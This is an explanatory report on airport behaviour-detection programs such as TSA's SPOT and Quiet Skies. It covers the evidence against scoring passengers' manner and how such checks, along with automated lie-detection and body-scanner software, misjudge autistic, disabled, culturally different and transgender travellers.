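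The airport explained more of the variation than any characteristic of the officer. TSA officials suggested this was because airports differ in their passengers, airlines and how readily the local police respond, but they could not supply comparable data for GAO to test the explanation. Some variation would be expected anyway. Officers had instructions to compare passengers with the local baseline, so a stiff or trembling traveller might stand out in one terminal but not in another.

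Internal investigators found cases in which officers had recorded behaviour that never occurred or exaggerated what they saw, according to files the ACLU obtained. At Honolulu, one officer made half of the 45 referrals that led to police intervention over six months, and only ten of the 45 ended in arrest.

### SPOT against random selection

A behaviour program is worth running only if its searches find more than the same number of random searches would. Random searches also provide an estimate of the base rate and spread false alarms evenly. At SPOT's rate of about 1 passenger in 13,000, someone who flew 20 times a year would have about a 0.15% annual chance of a random search, whatever their gait, clothes or manner. An attacker could not avoid selection by acting normally.

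DHS commissioned the American Institutes for Research, a non-profit organisation, to make this comparison. A statement published by the House Science Committee says the research was meant to measure the base rate of high-risk travellers as well as to test SPOT. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers selected under a random procedure and 23,265 chosen by their SPOT scores. The researchers counted how many in each group carried false documents, carried seriously prohibited or illegal items, or were arrested. Depending on the outcome used, SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk passenger. DHS published the study in April 2011 as evidence for the program.

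GAO obtained the data and concluded that the comparison could not support this claim. It first objected to how the TSA gathered the samples. The researchers had proposed sampling 143 airports, but the TSA used 43 whose managers volunteered and decided when and where to apply the random procedure. The TSA also added 18 airports more than seven months into the study because it had too few randomly selected passengers. As a result, 61% of the random searches but only 33% of the SPOT searches took place from July to September, when a different mix of people may have been flying.

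Officers did not always select passengers at random, as the random procedure required. At one airport, they called out a number that came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Elsewhere, local officials excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. The researchers visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months, when it was too late to correct much.

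The officers also knew which passengers they had chosen by behaviour and which by chance. An officer who expects a random passenger to be harmless may search less carefully. The researchers had trained officers to treat both groups alike, but GAO found signs that they did not. Every random passenger whom police arrested had false documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most of the arrested SPOT passengers had neither, and police held them for reasons such as warrants, drunkenness, disorderly conduct or suspected illegal entry.

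The scoring added another bias. Suppose a passenger needed 4 points for secondary screening and 6 for a call to the police. Someone selected for their behaviour would arrive at screening with at least 4 points and need only 2 more, while someone selected at random might arrive with none and need all 6. The passenger selected by SPOT would be much more likely to meet a police officer, and therefore to be arrested on a warrant, even if both were equally likely to have one. This may have heavily inflated the arrest figures, though it explains less about the items officers found in bag searches.

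DHS's study also examined 247,630 earlier referrals and reported that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with finding a high-risk passenger. When GAO repeated the analysis on all the records, it found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out to be low-risk on one or more measures. DHS had reported no indicators of the second kind.

Everyone in the database had already been selected, usually by passing the threshold. A passenger who got there partly by yawning needed fewer points from other signs, so yawning could seem to indicate innocence only because it had replaced a more informative sign. The negative results therefore don't show that yawning passengers in general are safer than others, though they do suggest that some indicators added points without adding much information. GAO in any case judged the records too unreliable for firm conclusions,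 because the database had let officers enter only eight behaviours per passenger and lacked basic checks for errors.

### The government's defence

DHS rejected GAO's 2013 recommendation to limit SPOT's funding until evidence supported the program. It argued that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors, and that an outside panel of 12 researchers and law enforcement professionals had accepted that SPOT did substantially better than random screening. It also objected to GAO's use of general research on lie detection, in which observers do little better than chance. DHS said most of those studies did not resemble an airport, where the stakes for an attacker are enormous. The department also had unpublished research that it could not release for security reasons.

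DHS added that officers looked for fear and stress, and sent people who showed them for a closer look, rather than trying to detect lies or terrorists as such. It argued that airport security has many layers and that removing one could weaken the others, so the TSA should keep its officers in place while it improved their methods. In 2010, it had made the related argument that the threat to aviation had required action before research was complete, and that no comparable program anywhere had been rigorously validated.

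Some of these objections have merit. Laboratory studies of lying cannot settle whether a frightened traveller should get extra screening, and a 13-minute search is a minor harm compared with a bombing. GAO answered that it had repeated the contractor's analysis before extending it, that the panel had not seen the study's data or full report, and that some studies of lying involved high stakes, such as police interviews of murder suspects. It also noted that the TSA's strategic plan for behaviour detection referred to finding people with "the intent to do harm", not merely nervous ones.

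The narrower aim of finding frightened people does not justify the program either, because it improves security only if attackers show fear at the checkpoint more often than harmless travellers do, and the comparison study did not measure that. Even if SPOT had been 52 times better than chance at finding false documents, nearly everyone it selected would still have gone free. In 2010, GAO asked for an analysis of SPOT's costs and benefits against alternatives such as random screening. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010), the TSA instead estimated the officers' added value, and GAO closed the recommendation as unimplemented.

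### Which passengers officers chose

SPOT's procedures required officers to apply the indicators without regard to race, religion, national origin or disability. The ACLU sued for the program's records in 2015 and received more than 13,000 pages, including TSA inquiries into whether officers had followed this rule.

The strongest evidence concerns Newark, where an internal investigation found that a manager had told officers to refer Dominicans, Mexicans and Puerto Ricans for secondary screening, and to go to the gates and pull out passengers who looked Latin American or Arab. The manager had also told officers to record behaviours falsely to justify the referrals. The TSA demoted the manager. In these cases the officers chose the passenger first and filled in the checklist score afterwards as a pretext.

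The evidence of profiling at other airports is weaker. At Miami, at least ten officers said in 2014 that a manager had given colleagues false information to get certain passengers referred. At Chicago, an anonymous officer claimed in 2013 that managers encouraged extra attention to passengers on Royal Jordanian and Etihad, two Middle Eastern airlines. The TSA found no evidence of profiling there, but it relied on data about only nine people whom officers had referred to police. In Honolulu, it found insufficient evidence that two officers had targeted Mexicans. In Boston, the DHS inspector general found no sign that officers had profiled passengers by race to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling". GAO asked 25 randomly chosen officers at four airports about profiling. Five said it was happening at their airport, and 20 said they had not seen it.

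Some of the material the TSA drew on linked terrorism with Muslims. One published indicator was a face left pale by recently shaving off a beard. The ACLU traced versions of it to police guidance that referred explicitly to Muslim men, and concluded that later lists had dropped the reference but kept the indicator. A 2012 memorandum from the TSA's head also shows that training for behaviour officers had until then used only Arab or Muslim examples of terrorists. The files contain more openly anti-Muslim presentations, some from outside the agency, but the ACLU acknowledges that it does not know whether these influenced the program.

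Immigration cases are harder to interpret. In the first period GAO examined, 39% of arrests were of people without legal status. The Intercept (2015) reported in a second article that SPOT mainly targeted undocumented immigrants, not terrorists, and that only about 4% of the people officers referred at one major airport over five weeks in 2007 were arrested. The TSA's head suggested to Congress that immigration arrests followed from genuine signs of deception. Both profiling and real fear may have played a part. People without legal status have good reason to fear uniformed officers, so an accurate detector of fear would flag many people who pose no danger to an aircraft.

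GAO's 2013 report described research with a small sample at a foreign airport that had a similar program. Passengers whom officers selected by behaviour were more likely than random passengers to face further questioning by security staff. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the selected passengers with others who had similar physical characteristics. They attributed the original result more to profiling than to behaviour.

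The American data could not show how common the problem was. SPOT's database did not record race or sex. GAO tried to match it with a law enforcement database that sometimes did, but too many entries were missing or could not be linked. In 2013 the TSA was planning a trial at about five airports to collect passengers' race and national origin, along with comparison figures for all travellers. In 2015 a study of possible disparities was still in development.

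### What nobody counted about disability

There is no comparable investigation for disabled or neurodivergent passengers, and no known count of how often SPOT selected them. The argument that it selected them disproportionately is based on its indicators. Trembling and a rigid posture were both on the list, so a passenger with Parkinson's disease could earn points for each. Avoiding eye contact, repeating gestures and showing emotion in unusual ways are common among autistic people. A deaf passenger, or one with an intellectual disability, may appear not to understand questions, which also earned points.

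The ACLU highlights only one direct reference to such conditions, a medical article on tremor that describes finding the cause as very challenging even for doctors. SPOT officers had seven days of training and half a minute to assess a passenger. Their rules forbade discrimination based on disability, but officers couldn't disregard a tremor as a symptom if they didn't know that an illness caused it.

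Passengers had some protection because they could explain themselves to officers in the queue, but this helped people who talk easily to strangers more than people who do not. At Minneapolis, an officer referred a traveller for additional screening for seeming to evade questions after the traveller had made clear that they did not want to talk. The TSA's civil rights staff wrote in 2014 that travellers had a constitutional right not to speak to behaviour officers and that such referrals kept recurring. Someone who cannot speak, or who freezes under questioning, might also seem evasive without having refused to talk. The files do not establish how often this happened.

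### The missing evidence and the end of SPOT

In 2015, Congress responded to GAO's findings by withholding $25 million from the TSA's headquarters until the agency produced evidence for the indicators. The TSA cut its list from 94 indicators to 36, hired a contractor to look for supporting research, and eventually gave GAO 178 sources.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports on an audit of the 178 sources the TSA had cited in support of its behavioural indicators. The auditors accepted only original research that met ordinary scientific standards and applied to the indicator in question. Of the sources, 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, or screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed other people's research without presenting any. The remaining 20 were original studies, but five did not meet accepted standards and 12 did not apply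 to the indicators they were cited for. The other three provided valid evidence for eight indicators. The TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28 indicators, which were still in use.

An indicator that lacks valid evidence may still be useful. Some signs may be impossible to study because attackers are so rare, which is also the usual reason for choosing anomaly detection. But the TSA chose these sources itself, after ten years of operation, and had already dropped most of its original indicators. Of the eight indicators that had support, seven had only one source each.

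The TSA stopped running SPOT's successor as a separate program in fiscal 2017. It abolished the specialist post and moved about 2,660 officers and $196 million into ordinary checkpoint screening. Officials said that GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts, and that the transferred staff would help with growing passenger numbers. GAO's follow-up notes on its report *Aviation Security* (2013) describe this process as continuing into 2018.

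### Quiet Skies

Another TSA program, Quiet Skies, extended the observation of passengers from the checkpoint to the aircraft. Jana Winter revealed it in the Boston Globe in July 2018. The program used rules about travel patterns and other records to select passengers who were neither on a terrorist watchlist nor under investigation. Air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, then observed some of them in the airport and on board.

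The marshals filled in a checklist much like SPOT's, marking whether the passenger fidgeted, sweated, stared or seemed unusually aware of the surroundings. They also noted whether the person slept or used the lavatory. Quiet Skies therefore combined two kinds of anomaly detection. Software picked out people with unusual journeys, as in the plate-reader program that led to Alek Schott's stop, and a marshal then watched them for unusual conduct. A marshal who knows that a computer has already selected someone may see a nap or a trip to the lavatory as significant.

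The TSA said that the program did not consider race or religion and did not aim to watch ordinary Americans. It compared the marshals' work to a police officer patrolling a neighbourhood. According to an August 2018 report in the Globe, the TSA told congressional staff that marshals had watched about 5,000 people in the preceding months and that none had merited further scrutiny. If 1 in 1,000 of those selected had been a threat, the chance of finding none among 5,000 would have been under 1%, assuming the marshals could recognise a threat. Later that year the TSA said that marshals would stop recording minor behaviours.

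Quiet Skies also lacked measures of success. In 2017, before it became public, GAO found that the TSA had no data on the effectiveness of either its behaviour detection program or the air marshals. In 2020 the inspector general of DHS concluded that the TSA had not properly planned or managed Quiet Skies. In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, announced the end of the program, saying that it cost about $200 million a year, had not stopped a single terrorist attack and had served political purposes. The department said that it would keep other forms of passenger vetting. The lack of a foiled attack is weak evidence against the program, because attacks are so rare that even a good program might not stop one. The absence of any measured benefit over random selection is a better reason for doubt.

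### What remains in 2026

By 2026 the United States had therefore closed both of its best-known airport programs for scoring passengers' conduct. Behaviour may still matter at American checkpoints, since GAO's notes record the end of a job and a budget but no ban on noticing nervous passengers. GAO's 2010 review found that the Secret Service, the FBI and the border agency treated reading behaviour as one skill among many, without SPOT's points. It is unclear how far checkpoint officers still rely on the 36 indicators.

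Other countries have used methods that don't depend on SPOT. Israel is known for questioning passengers at length before they fly, and El Al also relies heavily on interviews. In Britain, police have used Project Servator at airports, stations and other public places, where uniformed and plain-clothes officers look for people who may be scouting a site or preparing a crime. These approaches range from brief observation to long interviews, so SPOT's results do not transfer directly to all of them. The case against scoring passengers for fidgeting is stronger than the case against asking them where they are going.

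### Testing the story instead of the manner

The main alternative to watching for behavioural signs is to ask questions that a truthful person can answer easily and a liar cannot. GAO noted in 2013 that several recent studies had found unanticipated questions promising. SPOT's conversations were different because officers held them mainly after choosing someone by appearance and behaviour.

In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015), the British psychologists Thomas Ormerod and Coral Dando tested a questioning method called Controlled Cognitive Engagement at European airports. The officer begins with friendly, neutral conversation, then asks an open question, such as what the passenger does for a living, and follows it with one that tests the answer. For example, the officer might ask a passenger who claims to teach chemistry which topic the class has just finished. Liars cannot rehearse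 because there is no script. The officer notices whether answers become vaguer, shorter or evasive, comparing them with the passenger's own earlier answers rather than comparing the passenger with other people.

The researchers trained some security staff in this method, while others continued to look for suspicious signs. They then sent mock passengers with false cover stories through security among the real travellers. The trial was randomised and double-blind, which avoided a central weakness of the DHS study, whose officers knew how they had chosen each passenger. Staff who tested the stories detected 66% of the mock passengers, compared with fewer than 5% for staff who looked for suspicious signs.

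This is a large difference, and the airport setting makes it more relevant than a laboratory experiment. But the mock passengers were lying, whereas a real attacker travelling under their own name, to a city where they really are staying, could answer most questions truthfully. Even if screeners detected more liars, nearly everyone they flagged would still be harmless, because attackers are so rare.

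Questioning also shifts the burden onto passengers who have trouble answering. Someone with a tremor or an unusual coat can clear up a doubt by giving a consistent account, which the SPOT checklist made difficult. But a truthful traveller who stammers, has memory problems, is autistic or speaks little of the officer's language may give short or hesitant answers to an unexpected question. Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones should help, provided that the friendly opening gives the officer a fair sample of how they normally talk. The overall detection rates don't show whether this comparison helps.

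## Do nervousness, gaze and fidgeting reveal bad intent, and whose behaviour is misread?

The SPOT checklist was based on the assumption that people with something to hide look away, fidget or show fear. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption for decades, usually by comparing volunteers asked to lie on camera with others asked to tell the truth. These experiments cover only part of what a checkpoint officer needs to know, because they concern lying rather than violent intent, and researchers cannot recruit a sample of real attackers.

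### How liars behave

*Cues to deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and five colleagues, combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues relate to lying. On average, liars seemed tenser, were less forthcoming and told less convincing stories than truth-tellers. But many behaviours had little or no visible link to lying. Eye contact was almost the same in both groups, differing by about 0.01 standard deviations.

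Tension was one of the better cues, with liars looking about 0.27 standard deviations tenser than truth-tellers. If tension follows a bell curve in both groups, a random liar looks tenser than a random truth-teller 58% of the time. An officer who stopped everyone tenser than 99% of honest travellers would stop about 2% of liars. If 1 in 100,000 travellers is an attacker, about 1 in 50,000 of those stopped would be one, even if attackers were as tense as these liars.

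DePaulo's team also found clearer cues among people motivated to succeed, which gives some support to DHS's objection to laboratory studies in which liars have little at stake. But *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) found that even honest people look deceptive when they badly want to be believed, as an innocent traveller facing a missed flight surely does.

Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people had tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths to be lies, so a liar was only 1.2 times as likely as an honest person to be judged a liar. The harmless-traveller example at the start assumed a ratio of 80. The TSA had this paper, since the copy that the ACLU published carries a TSA records number.

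In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compared the cues that make people seem deceptive with the cues that accompany actual lies, and found that the two sets largely agree. Observers fail mainly because the cues are weak, and rarely because they rely on the wrong ones. This limits how much any training, such as teaching officers better cues, can help.

In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed techniques for monitoring behaviour or bodily signals to counter terrorism. It found no consensus, in the field or among its own members, that any of them were ready for use. Later reviewers have been more doubtful. Timothy Luke argued in 2019 that the published studies are too small and too selectively reported to establish that any behavioural cue to lying is reliable.

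Some psychologists reject this pessimism, arguing that two decades of negative reviews rely on the same 2003 analysis and that observers see several cues at once. Combining cues does help. Hartwig and Bond reported in 2014 that statistical formulas using several cues classified about 68% of statements correctly. But such formulas can include what people say as well as how they move. And if their error rate is the same for lies and truths, a liar is still only about twice as likely as an honest person to be classed as a liar.

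### Two ways a cue can fail

A cue fails if liars do not show it more often than other people. Even if they do, it can also fail because some honest people show it constantly. Suppose 40% of attackers and 20% of harmless travellers avoid an officer's eyes, a far larger difference than any experiment supports. If 80% of travellers with severe social anxiety look away, they are twice as likely as attackers to show the sign, so the cue would be misleading about them even though it is informative on average.

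Observers seem to treat unusual behaviour itself as a sign of lying. Psychologists have proposed that people overlook expected gestures but look for an explanation when a gesture breaks a social norm, and that deceit comes readily to mind. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* (Lim, Young and Brewer, 2021) sets out this theory and tests part of it. On this theory, looking away arouses suspicion mainly because the observer doesn't expect it, so an officer judging honesty is unintentionally doing anomaly detection. The theory also predicts that suspicion should fall when the observer learns of another reason for the behaviour.

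### Truthful autistic adults

Lim and her colleagues, psychologists in Australia, filmed 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic adults. Each did a computer task in a room with an envelope containing $20, then answered an interviewer's questions about whether they had taken the money. The researchers had told all of them to leave it alone and answer truthfully. Then 1,410 people recruited online each watched one video, believing that the person in it might have stolen the money. About half rated the person's truthfulness from 2 to 12, with higher scores meaning more deceptive, and the others rated credibility.

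Raters scored the autistic speakers 0.86 points higher for deception on a ten-point range (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33). The difference was modest, but all of it was error because every speaker was telling the truth.

The researchers had expected averted eyes and repetitive movements to explain the gap in perceived honesty, but neither did. Trained coders found that the autistic speakers looked away for 35% of the interview and the others for 29%, and that they made repetitive movements for 24% and 22% of the time respectively. Both differences could be due to chance. More than a quarter of the people who judged truthfulness gave averted eyes as a reason for their verdict, but averted eyes did not predict the verdicts. Something else in the autistic speakers' manner, which the coders did not isolate, made them seem less honest.

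After the first rating, the researchers asked each rater to suppose that the speaker was autistic, whether or not this was true, and to rate the same person again. The gap fell to 0.20 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the theory that knowing a reason for someone's behaviour reduces suspicion, although being asked to reconsider moments later may also have made raters more generous.

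Other results are mixed. Lim and colleagues discuss an experiment in which mock jurors found autistic witnesses as credible as others. Those witnesses were describing a first-aid incident and had no reason to lie, which may explain the result. A checkpoint is more like the theft interview. *The effect of autistic behaviors on evaluations of deception* reports three experiments on everyday conversation, in which people seemed more deceptive when they displayed behaviours common in autism, but the effects were weak.

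Logos, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview*, interviewed 43 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults by video, in the style of a police inquiry into hacking, and coded 19 behaviours. Autistic participants paused longer when it was their turn to speak (1.38 seconds against 1.20), took sarcasm more literally and, contrary to the stereotype, varied their pitch more. None of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Repetitive movement filled 67% of the interview for autistic participants and 63% for the others, so fidgeting was common in both groups.

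These findings weaken the simplest argument against checklists like SPOT's, that they must flag autistic people because autistic people fidget and look away. In the adults studied, the difference in those behaviours was small or absent. But the volunteers had agreed to be filmed, and few if any had an intellectual disability, so the samples probably leave out the people whose behaviour is most visibly different. Averages also hide variation within each group, and a threshold flags only people at the extremes.

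Judging suspects by what they say instead of how they behave reduces this problem but does not remove it. Bagnall, Cadman and colleagues (2023), in *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, had 65 people carry out either a burglary or an innocent errand in a virtual town, then questioned them as suspects. What people said distinguished guilty from innocent suspects far better than manner does in most experiments. Innocent suspects gave about 133 relevant details and guilty ones 78, and innocent accounts also matched the evidence more closely. But innocent autistic suspects explained an average of only 5.71 of the seven pieces of evidence against them, while innocent non-autistic suspects explained 6.73. An interviewer could mistake the missing explanations for evasion. The autistic participants also found the questions harder and the interview more stressful, even though the interviewer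 had been told to be encouraging.

### Meetings with police and airport staff

Autistic people report being stopped by police, but few surveys have a comparison group to show whether it happens to them more often. *Are autistic people disadvantaged by the criminal justice system?* cites an estimate that police had stopped and questioned 19.5% of autistic young people by their early twenties, but also cites research in which young autistic adults had less contact with the justice system than their peers. Among 35 autistic adults covered by *A Systematic Review of Autistic People and the Criminal Justice System*, 17 said that police had stopped them at some point.

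*The Vulnerability Experiences Quotient (VEQ)*, a survey comparing autistic and non-autistic adults, found a higher risk of police cautions among the autistic group but no higher rate of criminal charges. The researchers suggested that unusual behaviour may attract police attention even when people are no more likely to offend. They acknowledged that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference in charges, which are rarer than cautions. *Identification and support of autistic individuals within the UK Criminal Justice System* found that 52% of 394 officers surveyed in England and Wales did not feel knowledgeable about autism.

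The evidence for airports is testimony. North East Autism Society's *Autistic guide to air travel* warns travellers that security staff can be suspicious of people who avoid eye contact or stim (make repetitive movements or sounds to calm themselves). In *Counter terrorism campaign, a risk for autistics* (2017), an autistic writer objected to a British police video that advised travel staff to report suspicious behaviour. The writer feared that this meant reporting atypical people, and pointed out that the stress of a public place makes atypical behaviour more pronounced. In *Autism Spectrum Disorder (ASD) and the Family Inclusive Airport Design Experience*, families described security officers who did not know how to communicate with their autistic relatives.

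National Geographic reported that Pittsburgh's airport has trained its security officers to tell neurodivergent behaviour from a security risk. The airport evidently thinks the two are easy to confuse. Nobody seems to have published a count of autistic passengers flagged before and after such training.

### Tics, stammers, anxiety, deafness and unusual faces

For most other conditions, no experiment has measured false suspicion of the people who have them. The nearest evidence comes from actors. For *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, Lim, Young and Brewer (2022) filmed six actors giving truthful answers about the envelope, once with no special instructions and again while fidgeting, looking away, talking at length about palm trees, or keeping a flat face and voice. The 392 viewers who passed the attention checks each saw one video.

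Fidgeting raised ratings of deception by 0.70 standard deviations and the palm-tree monologue by 0.53. Looking away had no clear effect, and a flat manner had none. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a threshold that flagged 1% of the actors' ordinary performances would flag about 5% of the fidgeting ones. That estimate is rough, and the study's margin of error puts it between 2% and 12%.

That result is most relevant to people with tics, whose movements are repetitive and serve no visible purpose. There appears to be no controlled study of whether observers think people with Tourette syndrome are lying, and actors told to scratch or rock are an imperfect substitute. A person who suppresses tics in a queue may also look tense and distracted, and SPOT's officers could have scored those signs too.

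Stammering can be mistaken for lying because it disrupts speech in ways that people associate with liars. In a survey across dozens of countries, people named pauses, incoherence and filler words among the most common signs of a liar. In 2016 an American student who stammers wrote that a customs officer at Atlanta airport had detained her and treated her stammer as dishonesty. This is one person's account and does not show how often this happens.

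Anxiety disorders are the clearest example of the problem, because SPOT looked for fear and these disorders cause fear even in people who intend no harm. Lim and colleagues argue that social anxiety, schizophrenia, depression and Parkinson's disease could all lead observers to misjudge honest people, but they did not test people with these conditions. Their results count against part of this argument, because a flat face and voice, which are common in Parkinson's and schizophrenia, made the actors in their study seem less caring but no more deceptive.

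Deaf travellers may answer late, watch an interpreter instead of the officer, or fail to respond to an instruction they did not hear. No experiment seems to have tested whether officers read these behaviours as evasion.

Researchers have studied reactions to faces more closely, though seldom in connection with lying. Anna Jamrozik and colleagues found that people judged patients with facial disfigurements less trustworthy in photographs taken before surgery than in photographs taken after it. Kathleen Bogart and colleagues found that observers rated people with severe facial paralysis as less happy than people with mild paralysis. These studies show that people draw unfounded conclusions about character and mood from faces, but they do not measure how often security officers stop someone as a result.

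### Behaviour that is ordinary somewhere else

The best-known cross-cultural evidence comes from police interviews that Aldert Vrij and Frans Willem Winkel staged in the Netherlands in the early 1990s. They compared white Dutch residents with residents from Suriname, a former Dutch colony in South America. The Surinamese looked away more, smiled more, stumbled more in their speech and moved their hands and bodies more than the white Dutch interviewees, whether or not they were telling the truth. Much of this behaviour matched what Dutch people expected of a liar.

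The researchers then separated behaviour from appearance. They filmed actors in mock interviews, each behaving in a typically Dutch way in one version and a typically Surinamese way in another, and showed the films to white Dutch police officers. The officers found the same actors more suspicious when they behaved in the Surinamese way, so skin colour and features could not explain the difference. The films exaggerate one contrast between two groups at one time, and officers in a multicultural city today may have different expectations.

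Later work found a similar problem with what people say. Sharon Leal and colleagues (2018) interviewed 153 pairs of British, Arab and Chinese people. Some pairs had visited a restaurant together, and others only claimed to have. Cultural differences in how the pairs told their stories were more common than differences between liars and truth-tellers. An interviewer who learned from British examples how much detail an honest person gives could therefore misjudge honest travellers from elsewhere.

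As with autism, information helps. Paola Castillo and David Mallard reported in 2012 that observers were less biased against speakers from another culture after learning which behaviours were normal there. An officer at an international airport would need to know what is normal in a great many cultures and guess which one applied to each passenger. That guess could itself become profiling by appearance.

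### Sensors and avatars

From about 2007, DHS paid for a system called Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST) that would look for the same signs by machine. Remote sensors recorded a person's heart rate, breathing, skin temperature, eye movements, voice and body movement as they answered questions. Software then compared the readings with the pattern the designers expected of "malintent", their word for the intention to cause harm. The designers theorised that someone about to commit a harmful act would react to the questions differently from someone who was merely nervous.

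DHS tested FAST on volunteers and told some of them to carry out a disruptive act after the screening. In 2008 officials reported 78% accuracy in detecting malintent, and in 2011, after a field trial had begun, they put the laboratory figure at about 70%. A volunteer with a harmless task may feel excitement or embarrassment, and nobody knows whether a bomber feels anything similar.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is poor for screening. If FAST wrongly flagged 22% of harmless people, it would flag about 220,000 of a million travellers to catch about 8 of 10 attackers. DHS never put FAST into routine use at airports.

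The European Union funded a comparable project, iBorderCtrl, with about €4.5 million between 2016 and 2019. Travellers from outside the EU would register online before their trip, and an animated border guard would question them through a webcam about their identity, luggage and plans. Software would score tiny movements of the face and head for signs of deception. At the border, a human guard would receive the score with the results of other checks and decide what to do. The partners ran pilots with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

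The team had trained and tested the lie detector on 32 people playing honest or lying travellers. It reported an accuracy of around 75% and hoped to reach 85%. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%, and the test could not show how the system treats any minority. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system at the Serbian border in 2019 and answered every question truthfully, it classed four of the sixteen answers as false. One reporter's result is weak evidence of the error rate, but a system with 75% accuracy would still wrongly accuse many honest people.

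Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's unpublished documents. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency in charge had to reconsider some of its refusals, but let it withhold much of the rest to protect the partners' commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal in 2023. Neither court ruled on whether the lie detector worked, and outsiders still cannot check most of the evidence.

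### Newer emotion and deception software

Commercial products still infer feelings from faces and voices, and some webcam systems for monitoring exams look for similar signs. In a 2019 review of the research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. Software can therefore recognise a scowl accurately and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. European Union law now bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

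AVATAR, a border-interview kiosk designed at the University of Arizona, asks travellers questions while recording their eyes, voice and posture. One of its creators said in 2018 that it was right about whether someone was lying 60% to 75% of the time, and sometimes 80%. That is better than the 54% achieved by people judging unaided, and about as good as formulas that combine several cues.

General-purpose AI models can also watch a video and judge whether someone is lying. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) tested models of that period in twelve experiments. When the videos showed interrogations, the models recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so they accused about four in five honest people, almost as often as they accused liars. Newer models may well do better, particularly at checking what a person says against known facts, but the signals in a face will be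 just as weak.

### Are consistent machines fairer?

Developers argue that a machine applies the same rule to everyone, unaffected by fatigue or grudges. The SPOT records support the need for consistency, since officers' referral rates varied widely and a manager at Newark had ordered ethnic profiling. Software gives the same recording the same score each time and leaves a record that an auditor could use to compare groups, which SPOT's database could not provide.

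Hartwig and Bond attributed people's failure to detect lies mainly to the weakness of the cues, so an automated system that reads the same cues more consistently would still have most of the same problem. Applying one rule to everyone doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial emotion-recognition services, and both attributed more negative emotion to Black players than to white players. One service rated Black players as angrier even when it gave both groups' smiles the same score.

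A consistent machine also repeats its mistakes. If it scores a tic, a stammer or an unfamiliar pattern of eye contact as a sign of deceit, it will probably do so on every trip, while a different officer might not. The raters in Lim's experiment changed their minds when they learned a reason for the behaviour. FAST and iBorderCtrl had no comparable way to adjust the score for an explanation, and left that to the guard, who would already have seen the score.

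To test their claims, developers would need to record truthful people who stammer, have tics, are autistic or come from different cultures, keep those recordings out of the training data, and publish the false alarm rate for each group alongside the rates for trained officers and random selection. Neither FAST nor iBorderCtrl published such figures.

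## Why do body scanners stop people for their clothes, hair or bodies?

An airport body scanner's software detects objects by finding places where a traveller differs from a model of the human body. A turban, a thick braid or an artificial leg can differ from the model as much as a weapon does. The scanner still has a sounder basis than software that reads faces, because it detects objects rather than signs of intent, and an officer can check an alarm by touching the place it marks.

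### From radio waves to a box on a screen

The traveller stands in the scanner with raised arms while antennas sweep around them, emitting radio waves about a centimetre long. The waves pass through most fabrics and reflect off skin and off denser materials. A computer combines the reflections into a three-dimensional picture of what lies under the clothes. A metal detector would miss a plastic explosive, but a scanner can pick up its shape against the skin.

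At first, officers in a separate room looked at these pictures and decided who needed a search. After complaints about privacy, the TSA began installing software in July 2011 to interpret the pictures instead, and Congress then made it compulsory. The software compares each part of the picture with the pattern expected from a body with nothing hidden on it. If the two differ enough, it raises an alarm and draws a box on a generic outline of a person, and an officer pats down that part of the body.

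The software improved privacy, but according to GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014), it raised more false alarms in laboratory tests than the officers who had viewed the pictures. An officer may recognise a braid in a picture, while software that measures departures from a model detects only a difference. Lead officers at one airport later told GAO that anything that differs from the machine's standard algorithm sets off an alarm.

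The TSA counts an alarm as false only if the traveller has no object left on their body. An alarm for a forgotten handkerchief counts as correct, and an alarm for an artificial leg may too, so the agency's false-alarm rates probably understate how often scanners stop people who pose no threat. The TSA keeps the maximum false-alarm rate it allows classified, and GAO had to leave the laboratory rates out of its public report.

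### The male and female buttons

Breasts and genitals change the shape of the chest and groin, so the older software used different settings for men and women. Before each scan, an officer judged the traveller's sex by appearance and pressed a blue or a pink button. TSA's web page *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* explains that the software relied on "gender-specific inputs".

A transgender woman with breasts and a penis might fit neither setting. The software could mark her groin if the officer pressed the female button, or her chest if the officer pressed the male one. A breast form or other prosthesis could also set off an alarm. The software could also wrongly flag anyone whose sex the officer misjudged, such as a woman with short hair and loose clothes.

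Nobody has published the share of transgender travellers who set off the older machines. The evidence is this mechanism and the accounts of officers and travellers. In a 2015 survey by the National Center for Transgender Equality, an advocacy group, 43% of respondents who had gone through airport security in the past year reported at least one problem there related to their gender. That figure includes problems other than scanner alarms, and the respondents were volunteers.

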